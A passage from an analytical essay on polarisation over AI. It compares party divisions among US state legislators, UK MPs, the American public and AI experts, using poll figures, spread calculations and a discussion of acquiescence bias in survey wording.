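Voting records up to 2022 fit that prediction. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers over 1,700 votes by individual legislators in 32 final votes on AI bills. In 2019, AI bills divided Democrats and Republicans less than the average bill did. By 2022 they divided them more, and the division had grown faster than on other subjects. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support AI bills that protected consumers, while votes on bills to promote economic development showed no clear party pattern.

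Parinandi and colleagues offer no firm explanation for the trend, and 32 votes over four years are so few that a couple of bitter fights could change an annual average. The type of bill also matters. If legislatures voted on more consumer protection bills in 2022 than in 2019, the average vote would become more partisan even if no legislator had changed their mind. Even then, the early votes would not prove that agreement would last.

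These records are compatible with the survey of local officials, even though it found the parties getting closer between 2022 and 2023. Local officials answered a general question about whether the government should regulate AI, while state legislators voted on actual rules. A pseudo-consensus would be easiest to find on general questions.

The newest evidence comes from laws rather than surveys, and it suggests more cooperation between the parties than the trend up to 2022 did. Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) reported in February that legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI and curb the data centres that run it, while party conflict had brought Congress close to a standstill. In 2025, only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship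 or romance. In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed such laws or similar ones, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Laws on AI in mental health care and on fake intimate images were spreading in much the same way.

Most of the chatbot laws build on the two from 2025, which require, among other things, warnings to users. They are closer to Illinois's notice to job applicants than to a limit on what companies may build. They show that both parties pass such laws where they are in charge, but not how the minority party voted.

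Broader rules have had less success. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI, despite a warning from President Trump six months earlier, but that their legislators had retreated from earlier, wider-ranging bills. The retreat to narrower laws could mean that the parties agreed only on light rules, or that legislators were nervous about the president or lobbyists. Some of the remaining proposals were not light, as states were still considering what AI developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

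### Who should make the rules?

A recent poll suggests that Ohio legislators also divide by party over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. In March 2026, 40 members of the state's General Assembly answered six questions about AI in the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that 73% of the Democrats wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation, with 20% undecided. Republicans were more divided, with 28% for federal regulation, 40% for state regulation, 24% undecided and 8% against any regulation.

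The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% is 11 people and the 7% is one. Even so, the 45-point gap on federal regulation is too big to be due to chance if the respondents were typical of their parties. Its exact size is uncertain, because the margin of error is close to 30 points either way. The poll also covered only Ohio, and it was anonymous and voluntary.

These legislators disagreed much less about whether to regulate AI than about who should do it. 80% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans wanted either federal or state regulation. Who regulates matters because of preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own rules on a subject. The Ohio Republicans leaned towards state regulation, although a Republican president had told states to stay out. The US Senate had also voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a federal ban on state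 AI rules. Democrats who prefer federal regulation wouldn't necessarily welcome preemption either, since it can remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

About 38% of the legislators were undecided about whether the government should use more AI in its own work, and 39% about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Only 10% saw AI mainly as a cause of lost jobs, and most said they used it themselves. When so many legislators are undecided, a poll can understate how much they will disagree once they have to vote.

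### Members of the British Parliament

The American party gap could come from American politics rather than from anything about AI, so surveys of legislators in other countries are useful. In May 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 108 British members of Parliament, about a sixth of the House of Commons, for Appraise, a non-profit concerned with AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

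MPs from the two main parties gave nearly identical answers to at least one question. The technology news site Verdict reported that just 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs thought existing regulators had the skills or expertise to regulate AI, and that 69% of all MPs lacked confidence in the regulators. This agreement about a weakness in the current system doesn't show that they agreed on a remedy. The survey also predates the 2024 election, which replaced much of the House of Commons.

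In September 2026, more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill that would prohibit anyone from developing or operating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the United Kingdom. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. The government opposed the bill, although the bill's sponsor, Alex Sobel, belongs to the governing Labour Party.

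Some of the disagreement is therefore within Labour, and support for a ban crosses party lines. But the letter, which the campaign group ControlAI published, lists only people who agreed to sign. They make up about one in twenty members of the two houses, and the others could have opposed it, been indifferent or not read the email.

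## How much do ordinary people disagree?

Americans agree more about the speed of AI than about most other AI issues. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of adults said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Most of those who disagree with the majority are therefore content with the current pace, and few want AI to move faster.

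Some of that 27% may have had no real opinion. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, which asked much the same question in February but let people answer "not sure". 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about right", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The "too quickly" share hardly differs between the two polls, so the unsure people would probably have given one of the other answers if "not sure" had not been an option. But the polls were seven months apart, and opinion may have changed.

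### Good, bad or a bit of both

People's answers vary more on whether AI will do good or harm. Pew asked about AI's effect on society in February 2026 and about people's feelings towards AI in June. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the June results. In March, YouGov (2026) also asked about AI's effect on society. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports on a similar question asked by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Roser gives the figures from a Quinnipiac poll.

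| Survey (all 2026) | Subject | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| YouGov, March | Effect on society | 47% | 27% | 16% | 10% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Effect on the US over 10 years | 42% | 32% | 17% | 9% |
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% | 13% |
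| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | – | 34% | 11% |

A majority gave a negative answer in only two of the five surveys. In the first four, between 27% and 37% of people chose a middle answer such as "equally positive and negative". Quinnipiac's results leave little room for a middle answer, and its positive share is at least twice as high as in any of the others. The same public can therefore look like a worried plurality with few people who disagree, or like two opposing groups of unequal size. People who choose a middle answer aren't necessarily indifferent, since Dreksler and colleagues found that many people express both positive and negative feelings about AI.

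In YouGov's full results, 14% expected entirely negative effects, 33% mostly negative, 27% equally positive and negative, 12% mostly positive and 3% entirely positive. Scored from −2 to +2, and leaving out people who gave none of these answers, the responses have a standard deviation of about 1.0, well below the 1.4 of evenly spread answers. Most Americans are neutral or mildly pessimistic, and strong pessimists far outnumber strong optimists. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey that Roser includes, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

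People disagree more about how AI will affect them personally. In Pew's February survey, 31% expected AI to affect them negatively over the next 20 years, 23% expected a positive effect, 27% expected both equally, and 19% were not sure.

How many people express worry about extinction depends on whether a poll asks about a possibility or a prediction. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). These figures are compatible because people can worry about something they consider unlikely. Another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found 41% concerned and 45% not.

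### Democrats and Republicans

Party gaps in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Limiting environmental harm mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with countries like China mattered more to Republicans.

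Several other polls report results by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people think the risks are, and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers international competition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked employed people about their own jobs.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
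|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Worried about losing work to AI (Annenberg, February–March) | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries (Pew, June) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew, February) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
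| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| Very or extremely important for the US to lead in AI (Pew, June) | 34% | 54% | 20 points (Republicans higher) |

Party explains little of the disagreement, as was true among the state legislators. If the parties were equal in size, the 22-point gap on pace would account for about 5% of the variation in whether people said AI was moving too fast. The size of the gap is also uncertain. YouGov (2026) asked the same question about four months before AP-NORC and found a 5-point gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying "too quickly". The results may differ because YouGov uses an opt-in panel, or because the parties moved apart over the summer.

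In that YouGov poll, only 59% of independents said "too quickly" and 19% said "about the right pace". About a fifth gave neither answer, compared with less than a tenth of Democrats or Republicans. Almost nobody in the poll said "too slowly", so most of these independents were presumably unsure.

### Do they divide the way officeholders do?

In 2025, Republicans and Democrats appeared about equally worried about AI but differed on whom they trusted to regulate it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited, after several years in which Republicans had been more worried. But 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats,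 so Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. State legislators in 2021 had likewise agreed that AI was a problem but disagreed about what the government should do.

The public's partisan split resembles the legislators' less than it seems to, because trusting a government to regulate AI is different from wanting it to. Trust depends heavily on who is in power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The legislators, by contrast, disagreed about whether to have formal regulation at all.

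Ordinary Republicans may favor regulation more than Republican legislators did. In the Annenberg poll, majorities across party lines said the government had not done enough to regulate AI. The comparison with legislators is loose because they could choose milder options than formal regulation. According to ScienceBlog, 43% of the strongest optimists about AI's effect on the country also thought the government had done too little.

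Public agreement about the problem, the other half of the pattern, has become harder to find. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although supporters of the two parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Eleven months later, YouGov found a 24-point partisan gap on how serious the risks are. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better.

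### Divisions within the parties

Age divides Americans more than party does on how important it is for the US to lead in AI. Among adults under 30, 26% thought it very or extremely important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. That 30-point gap is 1.5 times the party gap on the same question.

A national figure can also stay steady while opinion shifts in opposite directions among younger and older adults. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Over those three years, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

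Polls on the pace of AI fit that trend, though they come from different pollsters. In January 2026, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to tell Fox News that AI was moving too fast. In Pew's February survey, between 61% and 65% of each age group said so. By September, according to Ortutay and Sanders, adults under 30 were more worried than those over 60.

Women are more negative about AI than men. In the February survey, 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026). The gap is wider when people are asked about AI's effect on their own lives. 33% of women expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one, while men were almost evenly split between the two, at 27% and 29% (Pew Research Center, *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, 2026). Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in which more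 people expected a positive effect on society (30%) than a negative one (24%), though Pew's sample of Asian Americans included only English speakers.

Education has no consistent effect. Graduates were more likely than other Americans to want the US to lead in AI (50% against 39%) and to think AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries (62% against 46%). Graduates also used AI the most and feared for jobs the most in a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. But a pollster quoted in AM 1460 The Answer's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* said concern was highest among less educated people. Worry about jobs in general may well follow a different pattern from worry about one's own job, so neither report settles how education relates to job worries.

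People who use AI tend to like it better. In YouGov's March poll, 62% of those who had seen AI in use but never used it expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. Some of this gap must come from people avoiding a technology they already dislike. Using AI also doesn't make people optimists, since adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (66% do) and the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%).

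### Other countries

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI, so their views are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans described AI's current effect on society as mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain. Gault (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. Wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

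This can be true even though American users are less negative than non-users, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides their use of AI. Pessimism about work also extends beyond the West. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cut jobs than to add them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

### How firmly people hold these opinions

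Many Americans don't claim to know much about AI. In March 2026, 14% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew a great deal about it and 31% a good amount, while 34% said just some and 19% hardly anything. The answers were almost the same a year earlier, although many more people were using chatbots by 2026. People's ratings of their own knowledge are unreliable, but their answers to more specific questions also suggest that they know little. Ipsos describes the United States as widely seen as the frontrunner in AI, but only 12% of Americans told Pew that their country was more advanced than China, while 36% said China was ahead and 33% were not sure.

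The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of weakly held opinions in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many switched sides from one interview to the next. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have resembled those from 1958 more than those from 1956. On whether to leave electric power and housing to private business, their 1960 answers resembled both earlier sets about equally. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on that issue and the rest answered more or less at random. Later critics blamed vague questions for much of the instability.

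Random answers to a yes-or-no question would split evenly, but weak opinions can produce a large majority if they lean the same way, perhaps because most of what people hear about AI is alarming. Suppose that 24% of people firmly believe AI is moving too fast and 6% firmly believe it isn't. The other 70% decide on the spot, each with a 57% chance of saying "too fast". That adds 40 points to the 24, for a total of 64%, as in the AP-NORC poll. If a pollster asks everyone again a month later, the total will still be about 64%, but nearly half of the undecided group, or about a third of the sample, will have changed their answer.

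The numbers are invented, and the real share of firm opinions could be much higher, but they show why steady poll results are not evidence of settled views. To find out how settled opinions on AI are, a pollster would have to ask the same people twice and publish how many changed their answer.

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, is easier to measure. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did list AI, so roughly two thirds of those who listed AI did not say extinction was likely.

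People may believe what they tell pollsters about AI even if they rank it low among their concerns. To vote on the issue, they need a candidate who offers something different, and many see none. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by ScienceBlog, thinks "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". A Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job told Ortutay and Sanders that he could do nothing to control AI.

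People have stronger views about AI projects near their homes. In the Annenberg poll, 49% opposed new data centres in their area (nearly two thirds of them strongly), 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. By October 2026, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, so the 6% from early June may now understate how much AI matters to voters.

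## Who is more divided when both groups answer the same questions?

A few studies have put the same questions to AI experts and the public. The largest is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on separate surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work for an AI conference in 2023 or 2024.

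The experts were much more optimistic than the public. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 25% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, while 56% of the public were. The two groups gave similar answers on some other questions. In both, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and about one in ten thought AI would be good for elections.

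These figures measure the gap between elites and the public. Comparing how divided each group is requires the full range of answers, which are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025).

### Computing the spread

These are the answers to the question about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, with a score for each.

| Answer | Score | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
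| Very positive | +2 | 25% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | +1 | 31% | 12% |
| Equally positive and negative | 0 | 23% | 33% |
| Somewhat negative | −1 | 11% | 19% |
| Very negative | −2 | 4% | 15% |
| Not sure | none | 6% | 16% |

Excluding the people who were not sure leaves 94% of the experts and 83% of the public. The experts' average score is (2×25 + 31 − 11 − 2×4) / 94, or 0.66. The public's is (2×4 + 12 − 19 − 2×15) / 83, or −0.35.

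One way to get the standard deviation is to average the squared scores, subtract the square of the average score and take the square root. For the experts, the squared scores average 158/94 = 1.68. Subtracting 0.66² leaves 1.25, and the square root is 1.12. For the public, the squared scores average 107/83 = 1.29. Subtracting 0.35² leaves 1.17, and the square root is 1.08.

The typical expert and the typical member of the public are one point apart on a five-point scale, but opinions vary about as much within each group. With samples of this size, a difference in spread of less than about 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

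The same holds for most of the survey. It had 24 questions with five ordered answers, covering AI's effects, its possible harms, and confidence in the government and companies. Across these questions, the spread averages 1.07 among experts and 1.08 among the public. The two groups' spreads differ by more than about 0.1 on only six questions, which are listed below with an asterisk, along with some of the others.

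| Question | Spread among experts | Spread among the public |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on medical care* | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| Effect on how people do their jobs* | 0.97 | 1.15 |
| Effect on the economy* | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Chance that AI makes people more productive* | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| Concern about job losses | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Chance that AI causes major harm to humans | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Concern about inaccurate information | 0.97 | 0.99 |
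| Effect on elections | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Effect on the news people get | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Effect on the environment* | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Effect on arts and entertainment* | 1.31 | 1.16 |

The public is more divided than experts on the subjects where experts are most enthusiastic. On medical care, 84% of experts expected a positive effect, so most of them chose one of the top two answers, while the public used the whole scale. Experts are more divided than the public about art and the environment, where they are less uniformly optimistic.

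Neither group is clearly more divided on possible harms. Experts were less likely than the public to think it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans (20% compared with 35%), but the spread of answers within each group is nearly the same. This is surprising because experts' estimates of extinction risk vary so widely. The answer scale must be part of the reason, since an expert who puts a risk at 1% and one who puts it at one in a million may both choose "not at all likely".

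Which group is more divided about jobs depends on the question. The public is, if anything, slightly more divided than experts about how much job losses worry them. But experts are more divided about how AI will affect the number of jobs. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs, 14% expected little difference and 5% expected more, compared with 39%, 33% and 19% of experts. When answers are scored from −1 to +1, the standard deviation is 0.77 for experts and 0.57 for the public, one of the largest differences between the two groups' spreads in the survey.

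### People who are not sure

Members of the public chose "not sure" much more often than experts did, and the calculation above excludes those answers. Excluding them seems right to me only in that a person with no opinion isn't disagreeing with anyone.

Counting unsure people at the midpoint instead lowers the public's spread on the general question to 1.00, compared with 1.09 for the experts. The public is then no longer more divided than the experts on the economy, but it is still much more divided on medical care.

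If you pick two experts at random, there is about a 17% chance that one expects AI to be good for the country and the other expects it to be bad. For two members of the public, the chance is about 12%. The chance is slightly higher for experts mainly because fewer of them are neutral or unsure.

### Divisions among the experts

Gender divides the experts much more than it divides the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women did, a gap of 10 points. Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on the study, called the gender gap "striking" in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*. Even so, gender explains only about 5% of the variation in whether an expert expected a positive effect.

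Experts' views also differ by employer, more on trust in companies than on general optimism. Among experts at private companies, 63% were positive about AI, compared with 55% at universities. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who worked for companies. Both groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI.

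### Is it expertise, or who the experts are?

Part of the difference may come from who becomes an AI expert, the same objection Kertzer raised about foreign policy elites. If men are more optimistic about AI than women, a mostly male group will look optimistic regardless of what its members know about AI.

The objection clearly applies here. Of the experts who responded, 74% were men, 86% had postgraduate education, 79% were under 45 and 50% were Asian. Pew Research Center reports the public's answers by gender, age and race, so we can roughly test how much these differences matter. Reweighting the public to match the experts' mix of men and women raises the share who expect a positive effect by about 3 points. Matching on age adds about 1 point, and matching on race adds about 7, because English-speaking Asian adults were unusually optimistic (31% positive).

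Together, the three traits account for 11 of the 39 points between the experts and the public, and perhaps fewer because they overlap. The main trait missing from the published breakdown of this question is education, which would have to explain the other 28 points to close the gap. That is hard to believe, given how inconsistent its effects are in other polls. Kertzer's objection therefore explains some of the gap in averages, but probably not most of it.

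The shortage of women among the experts matters more for the comparison of spread. The breakdown by gender groups answers as positive, mixed or negative, and on that coarser scale experts and the public have the same spread, 0.75. Among men, the public is more divided than the experts (0.78 against 0.71), while among women the experts are more divided than the public (also 0.78 against 0.71). An expert sample with equal numbers of men and women would have a spread of about 0.77, so the shortage of women makes the experts look slightly more united.

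Recruitment is another problem. Only 12% of the experts Pew Research Center selected completed the survey, and the published figures for them are unweighted. When few experts responded to the first invitations, Pew rewrote them to emphasize the topic more and later offered $25 gift cards. The new wording may have attracted people with strong opinions, which would make experts look more divided than they are.

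The gap can reverse with a different group of experts. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, technology experts were more pessimistic than the public on several subjects. For instance, 70% of the experts and 37% of the public expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on wealth inequality, and 67% and 51% expected the same for politics and elections. The public was clearly more pessimistic only on employment (55% of the public against 43% of the experts).

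### Disagreement between people and differences between topics

Some researchers have concluded that experts' opinions about AI vary more than the public's, but they mean something different by this. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 one-line scenarios for the next ten years, such as AI improving people's health or destroying humanity. They rated each scenario for likelihood, risk, benefit and how good or bad it would be overall, using six-point scales that the team converted to run from −100 to +100.

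On average, experts saw less risk in the scenarios than the public did (19 against 35) and judged them less negatively overall (−4 against −20). The public thought it fairly likely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, with an average of 18, while the experts' average was −24.

Brauner and colleagues found greater variance among the experts and took it as a sign of more nuanced judgement. They mainly looked at how the average rating changed from one scenario to the next. Experts tended to rate some scenarios very good and others very bad, while the public rated them all more similarly. Experts could show this pattern even if they all gave the same answers.

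The study's standard deviations don't show which group is more divided either. For the overall judgement they are 60.9 among experts and 57.8 among the public, but figures this large must come from pooling everyone's ratings of every scenario. They therefore mix disagreement between people with differences between scenarios.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of a part due to differences between scenarios and a part due to people disagreeing about the same scenario. The published averages for all 71 scenarios make it possible to separate the two parts.

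| Overall judgement | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 3,709 | 3,341 |
| Part due to differences between scenarios | 1,552 | 459 |
| Part due to disagreement about the same scenario | 2,157 | 2,882 |
| Spread within a typical scenario (square root) | 46 | 54 |

This reverses the result, with the public disagreeing more than experts about whether a given scenario would be good or bad. For how risky the scenarios were, the same calculation gives 55 for experts and 53 for the public, a difference too small to show which group was more divided. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, and correcting for that would raise the experts' figures by about a point. The researchers found many of the experts through their own professional networks, and these experts may be more alike than AI experts in general. The study has since appeared in the journal *AI & Society* as *Charting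 the AI perception gap* (2026).

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar finding about topics, from a 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults and 425 students who had just taken a graduate course in AI. Most of the students already worked in technology, but only 12% worked directly on AI, so they are at best junior elites. The students' support for using AI depended heavily on the purpose, while the public's support was much the same for every use.

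In the study, the students overwhelmingly supported AI in self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the automation of work, while the public was much more divided about all three. Both groups were wary of autonomous weapons, predictive policing and systems that recommend news or products.

The students were also more alike in their politics and values. On a five-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, the spread was 0.93 among the students and 1.23 among the public. The students varied less in their general distrust of technology too, and the study found that such values strongly predict attitudes to AI. Some of the public's extra spread may come from careless answers. By the researchers' measure, 26% of the public sample were inattentive, compared with 14% of the students.

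### Regulation and pace

Experts and the public agree more about regulation than about AI's benefits. In the 2024 surveys, 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 28% of experts and 21% of the public worried more that it would go too far. Among people who chose a side, experts were slightly more divided, with a third worried more about too much regulation, compared with just over a quarter of the public. The question offered both positions, so acquiescence bias can't explain the agreement.

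O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that average support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale, even though the students were 1.17 points more favourable to the use of AI. People can evidently be keen on a technology and still want the government to regulate it.

Opinions on the pace of AI differ more. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 machine-learning researchers from around the world and 396 US voters about 18 possible harms, from discrimination to extinction. Voters thought the harms both more likely and more damaging, and were more in favour of slowing or pausing AI. But both groups ranked the harms similarly, and more than half of each wanted international bodies to take charge of managing them.

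This study would be the best place to compare disagreement about severe risks, because respondents could put the likelihood anywhere from 0% to 100%. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues report averages and the uncertainty around them, not the spread of answers. The uncertainty ranges don't show which group is more divided, because a smaller sample produces a wider range even when people disagree equally. Anyone could calculate the spread from the anonymised data the team has published. The experts would still be a doubtful sample, since only about 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers contacted took part.

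### Legislators and the public

The December 2021 survey of state legislators borrowed some of its questions from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who had surveyed the public seven months earlier. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so the gap between them matters little. Both groups strongly supported the statement that AI should be "carefully managed", but it is so easy to agree with that it doesn't help distinguish them.

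The surveys also covered several of the same uses of AI, but the public rated their support for each use, while legislators compared its risks with its benefits. Across both parties, the share of legislators who thought the risks were greater ranged from about 22% for automating work to about 50% for online recommendations. Like the students, legislators seem to have distinguished between uses more than the public did, but this doesn't show that they disagreed more with one another.

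Legislators are probably more divided by party than the public is. In the 2021 survey, Democratic legislators were 29 points more likely than Republican legislators to want formal regulation. Pew Research Center found a gap of 9 points among the public in 2024, when 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were more worried about too little regulation than too much. Because the 2021 survey included few legislators, their true gap could have been as low as 11 points. The questions also differed, as the legislators had milder options to choose from.

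### Which group is more divided?

| Type of question | More divided group | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the country | Neither | Fairly sure for US adults and conference authors in 2024 |
| Benefits for medicine and work | The public | Fairly sure, especially for medicine |
| Effects on art, the environment and the number of jobs | Experts | Fairly sure, with the same limits |
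| Concern about specific harms | Neither | Fairly sure for everyday harms such as misinformation |
| Probability of catastrophe or extinction | Unknown | The paired study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues reports only averages |
| Whether a given future would be good or bad | The public | Moderately sure, from one mostly German study with few experts |
| Whether regulation will go too far or not far enough | Experts, slightly | Not very sure, because a different expert sample could reverse it |
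| Party gap on regulation | State legislators, probably | Not very sure, because the questions and years differ |

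## How much of the agreement comes from the wording of the questions?

Pew's question about whether regulation will go too far or not far enough is balanced, because it states both positions and asks which is closer to the respondent's own. Many AI polls instead state one position and ask whether the respondent agrees. These agree–disagree items are prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If 80% of people agree that the government should regulate AI, some of them would have agreed with almost any statement.

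### Testing for acquiescence bias

A single agree–disagree item can't separate people who hold the stated opinion from people who agree regardless of content. The usual test is to write a second statement with the opposite meaning and randomly show each respondent one of the two. Both halves of the sample should hold the same opinions, so if the share who agree with the original is higher than the share who disagree with the reversed version, some people are agreeing regardless of content.

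Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, tested opposite wordings of 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. On all but one, people endorsed a belief more often when that meant agreeing with a statement than when it meant disagreeing with the opposite statement. For instance, 64% agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% disagreed with the statement that he had not. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove the bias.

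The wording affected answers to questions about opinions as well as facts. Eighty percent agreed that presidential candidates should accept the result when they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed with a statement that they need not accept it.

To correct for the bias, Hill and Roberts assume that it adds as much to one version as it takes away from the other:

endorsement on the original version = p + d

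endorsement on the reversed version = p − d

Here p is the share who really hold the belief and d is the bias. The average of the two results is p, and half the difference is d. In the FBI example, p is 43% and d is 21 points. Hill and Roberts acknowledge that they have not tested the assumption that the bias is equal in both wordings. Reversed statements are not always exact opposites, but Hill and Roberts still found the bias when they kept only the clearest pairs.

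Acquiescence distorts estimates of rare beliefs the most. Suppose 10% of people agree with everything. If 70% of the others hold a belief, a poll will show 73% agreement, which is close enough. But if only 5% of the others hold it, the poll will show 14.5%, nearly three times the true figure. So polls asking people to agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction need more caution than polls asking whether AI needs rules.

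The bias can also distort the gaps between parties. Hill and Roberts found more of it among very conservative and very liberal people than among moderates, and more on statements that suited the respondent's politics. The link between ideology and belief in a set of widely reported fake news stories was 45% weaker on the reversed versions.

### Careless and fraudulent respondents

The size of the bias depends heavily on who takes the survey. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein repeated part of the experiment in August 2025 on two online platforms: Lucid, which Hill and Roberts had used for their main American survey, and Bovitz, a panel with better respondents. The average gap between the original and reversed versions was 15 points in the first Lucid survey, 12 points in the new one and only 5 points on Bovitz. Offering "not sure" as an answer didn't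 narrow the gap, and if anything widened it on Bovitz.

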